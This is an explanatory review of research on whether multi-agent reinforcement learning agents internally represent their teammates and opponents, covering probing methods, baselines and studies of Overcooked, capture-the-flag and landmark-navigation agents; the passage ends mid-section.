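# Representations of Other Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems

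## What it means for a trained agent to represent another agent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent is a program, today usually a neural network, that receives observations, chooses actions and collects a numerical reward. All the agents may share one reward, as in a team sport, or one agent's gain may be another's loss, as in chess. Either way, how well an agent does depends partly on what the others do, so it could benefit from information about where they are, what they will do next and how good they are at it.

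Trained agents play capture-the-flag, Dota 2 and several simpler games skillfully, often without their designers building in an explicit model of the other players. Researchers have examined the internal activity of these agents' networks to find out whether it contains information about other players anyway. The answer depends a good deal on what kind of information they look for and how they look for it.

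### Learning among other agents

In a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, for example, two agents share a small kitchen. One of them has to put onions into a pot, and one has to ladle the cooked soup into a bowl and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both agents the same reward. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in this kitchen with partners of varying ability.

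At every time step each agent receives an observation and picks an action, such as a step to the left. The rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action is its *policy*. Training changes the weights of the network little by little, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training pushes up is the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

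$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Mon-Williams and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so a soup delivered a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as one delivered immediately.

The other agents in the game are an agent's *co-players*. A co-player is a partner or teammate if it shares the agent's reward and an opponent if it competes for that reward. Formally, the game is a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each agent, and a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. Because these probabilities depend on every agent's actions, a change in a co-player's behaviour changes what an agent's own actions lead to. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules don't change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues point out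 in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that co-players break this assumption when they are also learning.

Good play therefore depends on the company. Beside a partner that is quick with onions and slow at the counter, an agent earns most by serving, and beside a partner with the opposite strengths it earns most by fetching onions. The policy that earns the most against a given co-player, or a given mixture of them, is the *best response*. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines best responses as a set, since several policies can tie for first place. A policy π* belongs to the set if

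$$U(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge U(\pi, \sigma) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where σ stands for the policies of the co-players and U for the agent's expected return. If every agent's strategy is a best response to the others', nobody gains by deviating alone, and these are *equilibrium strategies*. A kitchen with two equally able cooks can have two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the jobs, so the rules of the game do not settle what the partner will do.

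In some games every agent observes the full state. In others, such as poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives as examples, each agent observes only a part. The kitchen is a game of partial observation if an agent's view covers only the squares nearby. Even with the whole room in view, no single frame shows how fast the partner works. For that an agent needs memory, and a recurrent network supplies it by carrying a vector of numbers, its *hidden state*, from step to step:

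$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here oₜ is the new observation, and the policy chooses the action from hₜ. In the agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues, hₜ has 128 entries. Anything the agent retains from earlier in the episode has to pass through this vector, so the hidden state is the natural place to look for information about a partner. The layers of networks without memory also produce vectors of activations at each step, and the term covers these too.

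The choice of co-players during training also matters. In *self-play*, they are copies or past versions of the agent itself. An agent that has only cooked with its own copy may never have met a slow partner. In *population training*, the co-players come from a varied set of agents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 capture-the-flag agents side by side and drew each one's teammates and opponents from that pool. The learning agents of Weis and colleagues spend half their episodes with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which. Both methods are established enough to have their own sections in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer.

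### Five kinds of information about a co-player

The simplest kind is the co-player's current *physical state*, which includes its position, the direction it faces, and what it holds. In the kitchen, for example, the partner may be standing near the pot with an onion in its hands. The observation often contains this information directly, so the network only has to pass it on.

The *game situation* is how things stand in the game, with the co-player as part of it. For example, the partner may be holding the last onion that the soup needs. This fact depends on both what the partner is holding and what is in the pot, and a network can encode both without combining them. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a task that requires this kind of combination. Their learning agent earns 1000 points for eating food that a second, dominant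 agent cannot see, and loses 1000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see. To tell the two cases apart, the learning agent has to combine the dominant agent's position with the direction it is facing and the location of the food.

An *intention* is the goal or action that a co-player is going to pursue within the current episode. When the partner is empty-handed in the middle of the kitchen, it could be about to fetch a bowl or an onion. Everything else in the kitchen could be the same in both cases, so a network can represent the situation correctly without representing the intention. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks and defined an agent's intention as the landmark it covers at the end of the episode. This is easy to check, but an agent's position reveals its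 landmark late in an episode, so early predictions are better evidence that a network represents intentions.

A *trait* is a property that stays fixed for at least an episode. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied their partners' speed by setting the number of steps between a partner's actions, separately for each of the two jobs. A network may carry information that the partner is going for a bowl but none about whether it acts at every step or only at every ninth. A strategy can also be a trait. Weis and colleagues use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each of their fixed strategies consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so a single move reveals very little about the strategy.

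A *belief* is what the co-player thinks is true, and it can be false. The classic test is the Sally-Anne task. In the version that *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne puts it under the couch, and the person taking the test has to predict where Sally will look. The correct answer is the table, because Sally still believes the sandwich is there. In the kitchen, the partner might leave to get a bowl while the pot is full, and the other agent might empty the pot before the partner returns. A network could encode the empty pot, the partner's errand and the partner's speed without encoding the partner's outdated belief that the pot is full. When a belief is true, information about it is hard to distinguish from information about the world, so the most useful test cases are those in which the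 belief is false.

This ordering by difficulty is only rough. A trait that is visible in everything a co-player does may well be easier to detect than an intention that doesn't affect the co-player's behavior until the last moment.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers usually look for such information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, stress that their probes do not affect the network's training and only measure how well a linear rule separates the classes.

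Researchers first let the agent play, and record its hidden state at many moments together with the truth about the fact, which they take from the game engine. Say the fact is that the partner is holding an onion. The probe then has the form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives,

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers to be learned, and g, for a yes-or-no fact, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the hidden state has three entries and training has arrived at W = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. For h = (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) the sum is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into 0.71: probably an onion. For h = (0.1, 0.8, 0.6) the sum is −0.8 and the output 0.31: probably not.

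A probe should be scored on moments outside its training data. Neighbouring moments in an episode are nearly identical, so it is safer to hold out whole episodes. Mon-Williams and colleagues ran 20 episodes for each combination of partner speeds and kitchen layout, trained their probes on 16 and tested them on the other four. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies probing to language models, to look for representations of opponents' strategies and private cards.

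A probe's accuracy means little on its own. If the partner serves in 95 out of 100 episodes, a probe that always predicts "serving" is right 95% of the time. Matiisen and colleagues ran into this problem when one of their agents took the same landmark in 99% of the successful episodes in one training run. They based their main readings on agents trained with a shuffled order, which removed the imbalance.

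In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews baselines that guard against such mistakes. One is the accuracy from always guessing the most common answer. Another is the accuracy of a probe on the same network with random weights, which is often surprisingly high. A third is the accuracy of a probe on randomly reassigned labels, which it can only memorise. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, so a probe that gets 80% and 55% has a selectivity of 25 points. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones, which have more capacity to memorise.

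When a fact is rarely true, many researchers report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the fact holds than to a randomly chosen moment when it does not. Suppose three true moments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with the same output for every moment also gets 0.5, however rare the fact, because ties count as half.

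### Decodable, more explicit, used

A fact is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the hidden state better than stated baselines can. In the landmark task, each agent observes 14 numbers, four of which give the positions of the other two agents relative to itself. A linear probe could read those positions directly from the input, so reading them from the hidden state shows only that the network has kept the information.

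A stronger claim is that a fact is *more explicit* in the hidden state than in the input, meaning that the same kind of probe predicts it more accurately from the hidden state. A network without memory computes its hidden state from the current observation, so it can't add facts that the observation lacks, but it can make the facts already there easier for a probe to read. Matiisen and colleagues found this when they probed for the landmarks where other agents would end up. Their probe was right 50–70% of the time from the first hidden layer, where chance is 33%, and was less accurate from the observation.

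A network can rearrange its inputs so that a linear probe can read a fact it could not read from the inputs alone. Let x₁ be 1 if the partner stands in the left half of the kitchen and 0 if in the right, and let x₂ be 1 if it faces left and 0 if right. The partner faces the nearer side wall when x₁ and x₂ are equal, but no linear rule on these two inputs gets all four cases right. Suppose the network also has a hidden unit h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is active only when both inputs are 1. A linear probe on x₁, x₂ and h can then compute 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2h, which is 1 when the partner faces the nearer wall and 0 otherwise. But if the weights that lead from h to the agent's actions are all zero, changing h has no effect on what the agent does.

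An agent *uses* information only if changing that information inside the network changes the agent's behaviour in the way one would expect from what the information means. For example, if researchers overwrite "my partner is slow at serving" with "my partner is fast at serving", the agent should start leaving the serving to its partner. A fall in reward would not be enough evidence, since almost any damage to a network can cause one.

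Studies of language models show that a separate test is needed to tell whether a network uses the information a probe can decode from it. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed grammatical properties such as parts of speech from a model's hidden layers and found that losing a highly decodable property did not always hurt the model much. By contrast, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust the hidden layers, the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. *Inside the Loop* (2026) tests decodability and use separately in networks that follow a chain of steps. It uses probes to identify which intermediate steps are decodable, then replaces the internal states with those from a prompt with a different starting point to check whether the network relies on them.

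A failed intervention is also inconclusive. If pushing the hidden state along one readable direction has no effect, the direction may have been the wrong one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two sets of directions in the hidden state that differed in geometry but sorted language models' medical errors into three types with nearly equal accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%).

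### Emergent and built-in modelling

Modelling of other agents is *built-in* if a network contains information about them because its designers gave it a special module or training signal for that purpose. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trains a separate observer network to predict what other agents will do. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018), each agent uses its own policy to help infer the other's goal. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on labels for a partner's intentions in Overcooked. Modelling is *emergent* if the network was trained only to succeed at the task but came to contain information about other agents anyway.

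Only emergent modelling, which arises without being trained for directly, is evidence about whether a task forces an agent to model others. If designers train a network to predict its partner and a probe then finds the prediction, the training has worked, but the task may not have required the prediction. *SkyNet* (2026) reports probes on agents for a card game. The probes are scored by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for; at zero or below, the probe does no better than guessing the average. For the sum of the opponent's hidden cards, the baseline agent's hidden state gave no positive R², while one representation in a belief-aware version of the agent reached 0.168. That score is weak, but without the baseline for comparison, a reader could mistake the representation for one that emerged from playing the game.

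The line between emergent and built-in modelling is not always sharp. The capture-the-flag agents were also trained to predict reward and to control what appears in their field of view, and the kitchen agents earned small extra rewards early on for steps such as putting onions in the pot. None of these signals requires the network to output a fact about a co-player, so it is reasonable to count the representations in both sets of agents as emergent. Weis and colleagues tried one training method that uses reward alone and another that also trains the network to predict its future observations. In the prisoner's dilemma, these observations depend so directly on the co-player's moves that the second method comes close to built-in modelling.

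According to recent theorems, a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its environment. Must a network that learns from task reward alone, and succeeds among other agents, similarly contain information about them? If so, which of the five kinds of information does it need to succeed, and must it also use that information?

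## The game situation: what capture-the-flag agents encode about teammates and opponents

In capture-the-flag, much of the game situation consists of facts about other players, such as who is carrying a flag and who has just lost one. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that beat strong human players at the game, then searched the agents' networks for such facts (*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, *Science*, 2019; preprint 2018). The networks contained a good deal of information about the flags and who had them. It is less clear how much of this information comes from keeping track of the other players.

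### The game and the agents

Two teams, usually of two players each, start from opposite bases, each with a flag. To score, a player touches the other team's flag, carries it home and touches its own team's flag, which must be at the base. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which is then *stray*. A player who touches a stray flag returns it to base immediately if it belongs to their own team, and picks it up otherwise. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A team can't score while the other team has its flag, so it helps an agent to know where both flags are.

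The map is different in every game, and each agent sees only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own point of view, 15 times a second. Its field of view is 90 degrees wide, so it can't see a teammate who is behind it or in another room. The players can't send each other messages. The image also shows which team the player is on, the status of its shield and the status of the flags.

Two recurrent networks process what the agent sees. The fast one updates its hidden state at every step, and the slow one does so only once every several steps, with an initial interval of between 5 and 20. The slow network's state gives a forecast, in the form of a probability distribution P over a short vector of numbers. The fast network revises this into a distribution Q in the light of new images, and the agent chooses its action from a vector drawn from Q. Training maximises

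$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R] - D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where R is the return and the second term measures how far Q departs from P. This penalty favours slow states that hold information with a use over several steps, and who is carrying a flag is information of that sort. Both networks also share an external memory, a store of vectors that they can write to and read from later. The probes read the hidden states of the two networks together, but not the contents of the external memory.

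The 30 agents in the population learned in parallel. For each training game, Jaderberg and colleagues picked one agent at random and then drew three others, favouring agents of similar skill. If the first agent would beat another with probability p, the chance of drawing that other agent was proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An evenly matched agent gets a weight of 1, and one that the first agent would beat five times in six gets e⁻², or about 0.14. The agents therefore met varied co-players, but mostly ones close to their own skill level. They probably had less reason to represent a co-player's ability than if their co-players had varied widely in skill.

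A reward given only for winning came too rarely for the agents to learn anything. Instead, each agent had its own internal reward, with a separate weight for each of 13 game events. Three of these events were a teammate picking up, returning or capturing a flag, and three were an opponent doing the same. The starting weights were random in size but positive for events that help the team and negative for events that hurt it. From time to time, a weaker agent copied the network and reward weights of a stronger one, and the training procedure then made small random changes to them, so the weights evolved towards those that produced wins. As a result, an agent's reward could change when its teammate picked up a flag. The fast network received the previous step's reward as an input, so it could register the pick-up even if the teammate was out of sight.

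### Two hundred questions

Jaderberg and colleagues defined 200 yes-or-no features by asking 40 questions about the state of the game at each of five times, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it. The features include whether the agent has the flag, whether it saw its teammate recently, and whether it will soon be in the opponents' base. The game engine supplied the true answers.

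For each feature, they trained a linear probe by logistic regression on 4.5 million game situations, as many as one player goes through in 1,000 full games. They balanced the regression so that the "yes" and "no" cases counted equally in total, however rare either was. They used three-fold cross-validation, dividing the episodes into three groups and testing on each group after training on the other two. For comparison, they also probed an agent trained by self-play and an untrained copy of the main network with random weights.

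In the text, Jaderberg and colleagues report scores for one feature, "both flags are stray". The probe reached an AUC of 91% on the full agent and 70% on the self-play agent. The two flags may well be in different rooms, so an agent often cannot see both at once. Jaderberg and colleagues cite the result as an example of how well the full agent encodes features related to the past.

The cause of the 21-point gap is unclear. The self-play agent had no population of co-players, no slow network and no evolved rewards. It earned the game's standard points, which are zero when a teammate or an opponent picks up a flag, so its reward contained less information about who was carrying which flag. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. The feature is also only indirectly about other players. It implies that nobody is carrying a flag, but it doesn't include any player's position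 or actions.

The questions about the future also need careful interpretation. Twenty frames is about 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's steps, or a third of a second if it is one of the 60 frames the game runs each second. Flags rarely change hands that quickly, so a probe could do well on "will my teammate have the flag?" by reading whether the teammate has it now. Showing that the network contains a prediction would require comparing the probe with a baseline that assumes nothing changes, or testing only the moments just before a change. Probes of OpenAI Five, a team of Dota 2 agents, cover events further in the future.

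During training, features of the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by those of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag. Information about tagging and about the teammate's situation came later. Knowing which player has a flag is of little use to an agent that can't yet find one. The order also fits the agents' internal rewards, which early on put a large weight on picking up the opposing flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture roughly doubled.

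### A unit that signals the teammate's flag

A linear probe can combine hundreds of units that each carry only a little information. Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for *selective units*, single artificial neurons whose activation alone is enough to determine whether a fact holds. They recorded 100 games against a pair of scripted bots of medium skill. For each fact, they then fitted a decision tree with one unit and one threshold, which gives one answer when the unit's activation is above the threshold and another when it is below.

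The fitting procedure chooses the unit and threshold that best separate true cases from false ones, as measured by Gini impurity. If a share p of the moments in a group are true cases, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when all are true or all are false. Suppose the teammate holds the flag in 20 of 100 moments, so the impurity is 0.32. If a threshold on one unit puts 19 true cases and one false case on one side, and one true case and 79 false ones on the other, the average impurity falls to about 0.04. A rule based on this threshold would be right in 98 of the 100 moments. A unit counted as distinctly selective if its rule was right on more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps.

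The full agent had four highly selective units, while the self-play agent had two. One of the four was active when the agent's teammate held the opposing team's flag. *Capture the Flag*, a post on DeepMind's website by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), describes another that was active when the other team had taken the agent's flag.

A unit can still meet the 97% criterion with up to 13,500 errors, and because the criterion measures plain accuracy, it is easy to meet when the fact is rarely true. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted each unit's activations separately for the different game situations, which is a better check. Based on these plots, they describe the teammate unit as active if and only if the teammate has the flag.

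After about 45,000 of the 450,000 training games, this information was spread over many units in the network. By about 200,000 games, a single unit carried it. The agents improved quickly over the same period, passing the average human player at around 100,000 games and strong players at around 180,000. The timing doesn't show that the change helped them play better, since a network can use a fact just as well when it is spread over fifty units as when it is concentrated in one. But a single unit is easy to experiment on, because researchers can change one number and watch what the agent does.

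### Is the unit reading the screen?

Since every player's screen displays the status of the flags, a network might be able to work out that its teammate has the flag without ever seeing the teammate. In a game of two against two, only two players can carry the opposing flag: the agent and its teammate. Let c be 1 if someone is carrying the opposing flag and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the agent itself is carrying it. Then

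$$\text{teammate has the flag} = c - m.$$

This gives 0 − 0 = 0 if nobody has the flag, 1 − 1 = 0 if the agent has it, and 1 − 0 = 1 if the teammate has it. A single unit with a positive weight on c and a negative weight on m can do this subtraction. The shortcut is simpler for the agent's own flag, because only an opponent can carry it.

The shortcut depends on whether the display distinguishes a carried flag from one lying on the ground. If it does, it supplies c directly. If it shows only that the flag is away from its base, the network needs another way to tell the two apart. The supplement to the preprint lists flag status among the things on the screen but doesn't describe how the display represents it.

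Reward is another possible source, but it is insufficient on its own. A teammate's pick-up is one of the 13 events, so it can produce a recognisable reward, which the network could remember. But no event covers an opponent tagging the teammate, so an agent relying on reward alone would often miss when its teammate dropped the flag, and a unit that worked this way would stay active too long.

Jaderberg and colleagues do report one piece of evidence about what drives such a unit. For each pixel of the image, they calculated how much a small change in that pixel would change the unit's activation:

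$$S_{ij} = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} \right\|_1,$$

where f is the unit's activation and x_{ij} holds the three colour values of the pixel at position (i, j). They show the result for a unit that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first, the unit was most sensitive to the pixels showing the opponent with the flag. A little later it was sensitive to both opponents. After someone had tagged the carrier and the flag had gone back, it was most sensitive to the on-screen information.

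So this unit appears to draw on both the display and the sight of an opponent, at least when the carrier is in view. But this is a single situation, chosen for illustration, and it involves the unit for opponents rather than the one for the teammate. The method also measures sensitivity to very small changes, so it can't tell us whether the unit would still work without the display.

A direct test would be to cover the display and repeat the analysis. If the unit still tracked whether the teammate had the flag, its activity would have to depend on glimpses of the teammate, on reward, or on memory. A second test could use the games the agents played in larger teams, of up to four, where the subtraction shows only that some teammate has the flag. A unit that tracked one particular teammate would need information beyond the subtraction. The published analysis includes neither test.

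The table applies the same question to the other facts that Jaderberg and colleagues mention.

| Fact | Whom it concerns | What could reveal it without observing a co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Both flags are stray | No player directly | The flag display |
| An opponent has our flag | One of the opponents | The flag display, or a drop in reward at the pick-up |
| My teammate has the opposing flag | The teammate | The flag display, combined with whether the agent itself is carrying the flag |
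| I saw my teammate recently | The agent's view of its teammate | Nothing, but a memory of recent images is enough |
| I will soon be in the opponents' base | The agent itself | Its own position and direction |

Even if the teammate unit depends entirely on the display, it represents something about the teammate. The network had to learn to combine the flag's status with whether the agent was carrying it, and nobody trained it to output whether the teammate had the flag. The unit therefore carries emergent information about the game situation, but it is not good evidence that the network tracks the teammate's location on the map.

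None of the facts in the table is a belief or lasting trait of a co-player. With 30 agents in the population, one could train a probe to tell which of them the agent was playing with, or whether an opponent tends to attack or defend, but Jaderberg and colleagues report no such probe. They also didn't change the activation of any selective unit to see how the agent's play would respond, so the evidence shows that the information can be decoded but not that the agents use it.

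### Clusters of hidden states

Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, which maps each high-dimensional vector to a point on a plane and keeps close neighbours together as far as possible. They coloured each point by the game situation at that moment, a combination of the status of the flags, the kind of room the agent was in, and whether it was waiting to re-enter the game after being tagged. Points of the same colour formed clusters.

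t-SNE had no access to the colours, so the clusters show that the network responds in similar ways to moments that are alike in these respects. A visible cluster also suggests that the situation has a large effect on the hidden state, whereas a probe learns from labels and might detect a faint signal that contributes little to the network's overall activity.

The t-SNE picture doesn't show why the hidden states cluster. On the indoor maps, the red team's base is red, the blue team's base is blue, other rooms are grey and narrow corridors are yellow, so a network could group its hidden states by room just by responding to the colour of the walls. It may likewise group them by flag status just by responding to the flag display. Consecutive moments of a game also have similar hidden states, which by itself tends to produce clusters. The distances between clusters in a t-SNE picture mean very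 little, so two clusters appearing close together doesn't show that the network treats those situations as nearly the same.

The self-play agent played from the same kind of images as the full agent, with the same coloured walls and the same display, but its hidden states were much less clearly clustered, especially by who had which flag. The images alone therefore can't explain the full agent's clusters. The full agent's training or architecture must have made its hidden states depend more on who had which flag.

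A related analysis shows which units respond to a given fact. For each unit, Jaderberg and colleagues took its average activation when the fact was true and subtracted its average when the fact was false:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 0].$$

A fact spread over the network produces many small differences instead of one large difference in a single unit. Like the clusters, these differences can reflect other things that tend to happen at the same time. If a teammate usually has the flag when the agent is defending its own base, units that respond to the base will also differ between times when the teammate has the flag and times when it doesn't.

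The agents seem to have used their external memory mainly to store information about places. Once an agent had found the entrances to both bases on an indoor map, it most often read memories it had written at those entrances. The analysis covered where the agent was when it wrote each memory but not which players were in view, so the memories could also contain information about other players.

### A later unit for the presence of another agent

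Another group at DeepMind found a comparable unit in agents trained for a different game (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*). The agents have to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changes from episode to episode. For part of the time, an expert co-player that knows the order is present for the agent to follow. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether the expert was present from the agent's memory state, and picked out the unit to which the classifier gave the most weight. The activation of this "social neuron" clearly indicated whether the expert was there.

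Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that an extra training task, predicting the co-player's position, was at least partly responsible for this unit. Probes for the expert's presence had markedly different accuracies on agents trained with and without the task, and agents trained without it scored nothing in the game. The capture-the-flag agents had no such training signal, so their teammate unit is better evidence of what can emerge from playing a game.

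The behavioural evidence, however, is stronger in the later study. Each game has two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, and Bhoopchand and colleagues had the expert demonstrate one of them. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown, so the agent's behaviour clearly depended on what its co-player had done. Bhoopchand and colleagues also altered the data behind their probes to see how the probes' accuracy changed, but this tests what the probes rely on rather than what the agent does with the unit.

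The agents also copied an expert that demonstrated an incorrect order, and they kept repeating that order after the expert had left. They had met only near-perfect experts in training, so they had never needed to distinguish reliable co-players from unreliable ones.

### Playing with and against people

Jaderberg and colleagues tested their agents in a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games, randomly mixing people and agents as teammates and opponents. Teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a team of two agents only when paired with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues report that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than other humans.

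The agents had never played with people before, so they could evidently cooperate with strangers. This doesn't require a detailed model of the stranger, because an agent that defends its base well is useful to almost any teammate. About midway through training, the agents commonly followed their teammates, but by the end they had mostly stopped doing so and defended their home base more often. Defending a base, unlike following a teammate, doesn't require keeping the teammate in view.

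Better reflexes and aim also account for some of the agents' success. The agents hit opponents with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. They took about a quarter of a second to attempt a tag after an opponent came into view, compared with more than half a second for humans. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them.

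In a version of the game with no opponents, two copies of the full agent captured an average of 37 flags per match, compared with 23 for two copies of an agent without the slow network and nine for two self-play agents. The full agents had learned to coordinate their movement through the maze in a way the others hadn't. But because both players in each pair were copies of the same agent, they could have coordinated through shared habits rather than by tracking each other.

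Two professional games testers, playing as a team against two agents, learned to win consistently after six hours of practice on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. They used exploratory games to study and map the agents' preferred routes, then talked to each other while playing to time their captures and avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they could not prepare this way, and even after twelve hours of practice they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

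The testers won by building a model of the agents, and the agents failed to counter their strategy. An agent that inferred its opponents' strategy during a game might have noticed that they were avoiding certain corridors and changed its route. But whatever the agents represented within a game, their weights were fixed, so they could not learn from one game to the next, whereas the testers accumulated hours of experience. The agents had also never trained against opponents who studied them on one map. They might have encoded the testers' routes without having learned how to respond to them, and only a probe for the opponents' strategy, run on those games, could have shown whether they did encode them.

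## Intentions: whether agents encode what others are about to do

The capture-the-flag probes predicted at most 20 frames ahead, and flags seldom change hands that quickly. Evidence about intentions has to come from later outcomes that are not already obvious from the present situation. Researchers have looked for such evidence in a small navigation task, the team game Dota 2, simulated traffic and chess. In each case, probes could predict something another agent would do, but it is harder to tell whether the network encoded that agent's intention or only facts from which a probe could guess it.

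### What counts as decoding an intention

In these studies, the intention a probe has to predict is what the co-player went on to do. The co-player doesn't need a plan in any richer sense. It may be a network that chooses each action afresh, as long as the probe can predict where its behaviour leads.

A probe can often do this by extending a movement that is already under way. Suppose the partner in the Overcooked kitchen is carrying a full bowl towards the counter. If its position is x and its velocity is v, then k steps later it will be near

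$$x_{t+k} \approx x_t + k\,v_t,$$

and a probe that predicts "serving" may need nothing else. The direction a partner is facing can be just as revealing. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains a separate module to estimate a partner's location and intention, and hides part of the module's input to remove "a direct orientation shortcut".

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes. It uses probes to predict the agent's own future moves and compares these probes with probes on the raw observation. This comparison can mislead, because a linear probe on the observation can fail at things that a simple formula gets right, as happens in the landmark task.

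### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen and colleagues published their study of three agents and three landmarks as a preprint in 2018 and in a longer journal version in December 2022. The agents' reward decreases with each collision and as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent increases.

Each agent's policy network takes 14 inputs: the agent's own velocity (two numbers) and position (two), the relative positions of the landmarks (six), and the other agents' positions (four). The network has two hidden layers of 128 units each and no memory. During training only, a separate network called a critic estimates the value of each action from the observations and actions of all three agents, and the training procedure uses these estimates to improve the policies. Training does not require a policy network to output another agent's landmark, so any information about it is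 emergent.

After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 time steps each. They trained a separate linear probe for each step, so the probe for the first step could not benefit from what is visible at the last. They also trained probes on the observations, the second hidden layer and the actions. They used only episodes in which each of the other agents ended up covering exactly one landmark.

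In the journal version, which used four-fold cross-validation, probes on the first hidden layer identified another agent's final landmark 55–80% of the time, depending on the time step. The preprint reported 50–70%, based on a single split into training and test episodes. Accuracy was already above the chance level of 33% at the first step and rose during the episode. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the observations or the actions were close to chance. The probes generally predicted an agent's own final landmark better than the other agents' landmarks.

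Whatever the first layer encodes about the other agents' targets comes from a single snapshot of every agent's position. The network could not have got these results by extrapolating motion, because its input doesn't include the other agents' velocities and it has no memory with which to compare their positions from one step to the next.

A snapshot still allows a simple guess, which is that each agent will go to the landmark nearest to it. Matiisen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the probes beat chance at the first step. A linear probe on the observation can't make this guess. Let a be the other agent's position and l₁ and l₂ the positions of two landmarks, all relative to the observing agent. The other agent is closer to landmark 1 when

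$$|a-l_1|^2 < |a-l_2|^2, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 2a\cdot(l_1-l_2) > |l_1|^2-|l_2|^2.$$

Every term here is a product of two inputs or the square of one, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. It therefore does badly even at the last step, when the other agent may be at its landmark. The probe's low score from the observations is weak evidence that the landmarks were hard to predict.

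The first hidden layer can make distances easier for a linear probe to read, and even a layer with random weights might do this to some extent. Matiisen and colleagues don't report probe results for an untrained network, or how often guessing the nearest landmark would be right. Without these baselines, the probes don't show that the layer encodes anything beyond which landmark each agent is close to.

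### Landmark habits and partners that never adapt

Matiisen and colleagues found that, in one training run, each agent usually took the same landmark. Agent 1 took landmark 1 in 74% of successful episodes, agent 2 took landmark 2 in 75%, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99%. Always guessing an agent's most frequent landmark would have been right 83% of the time on average.

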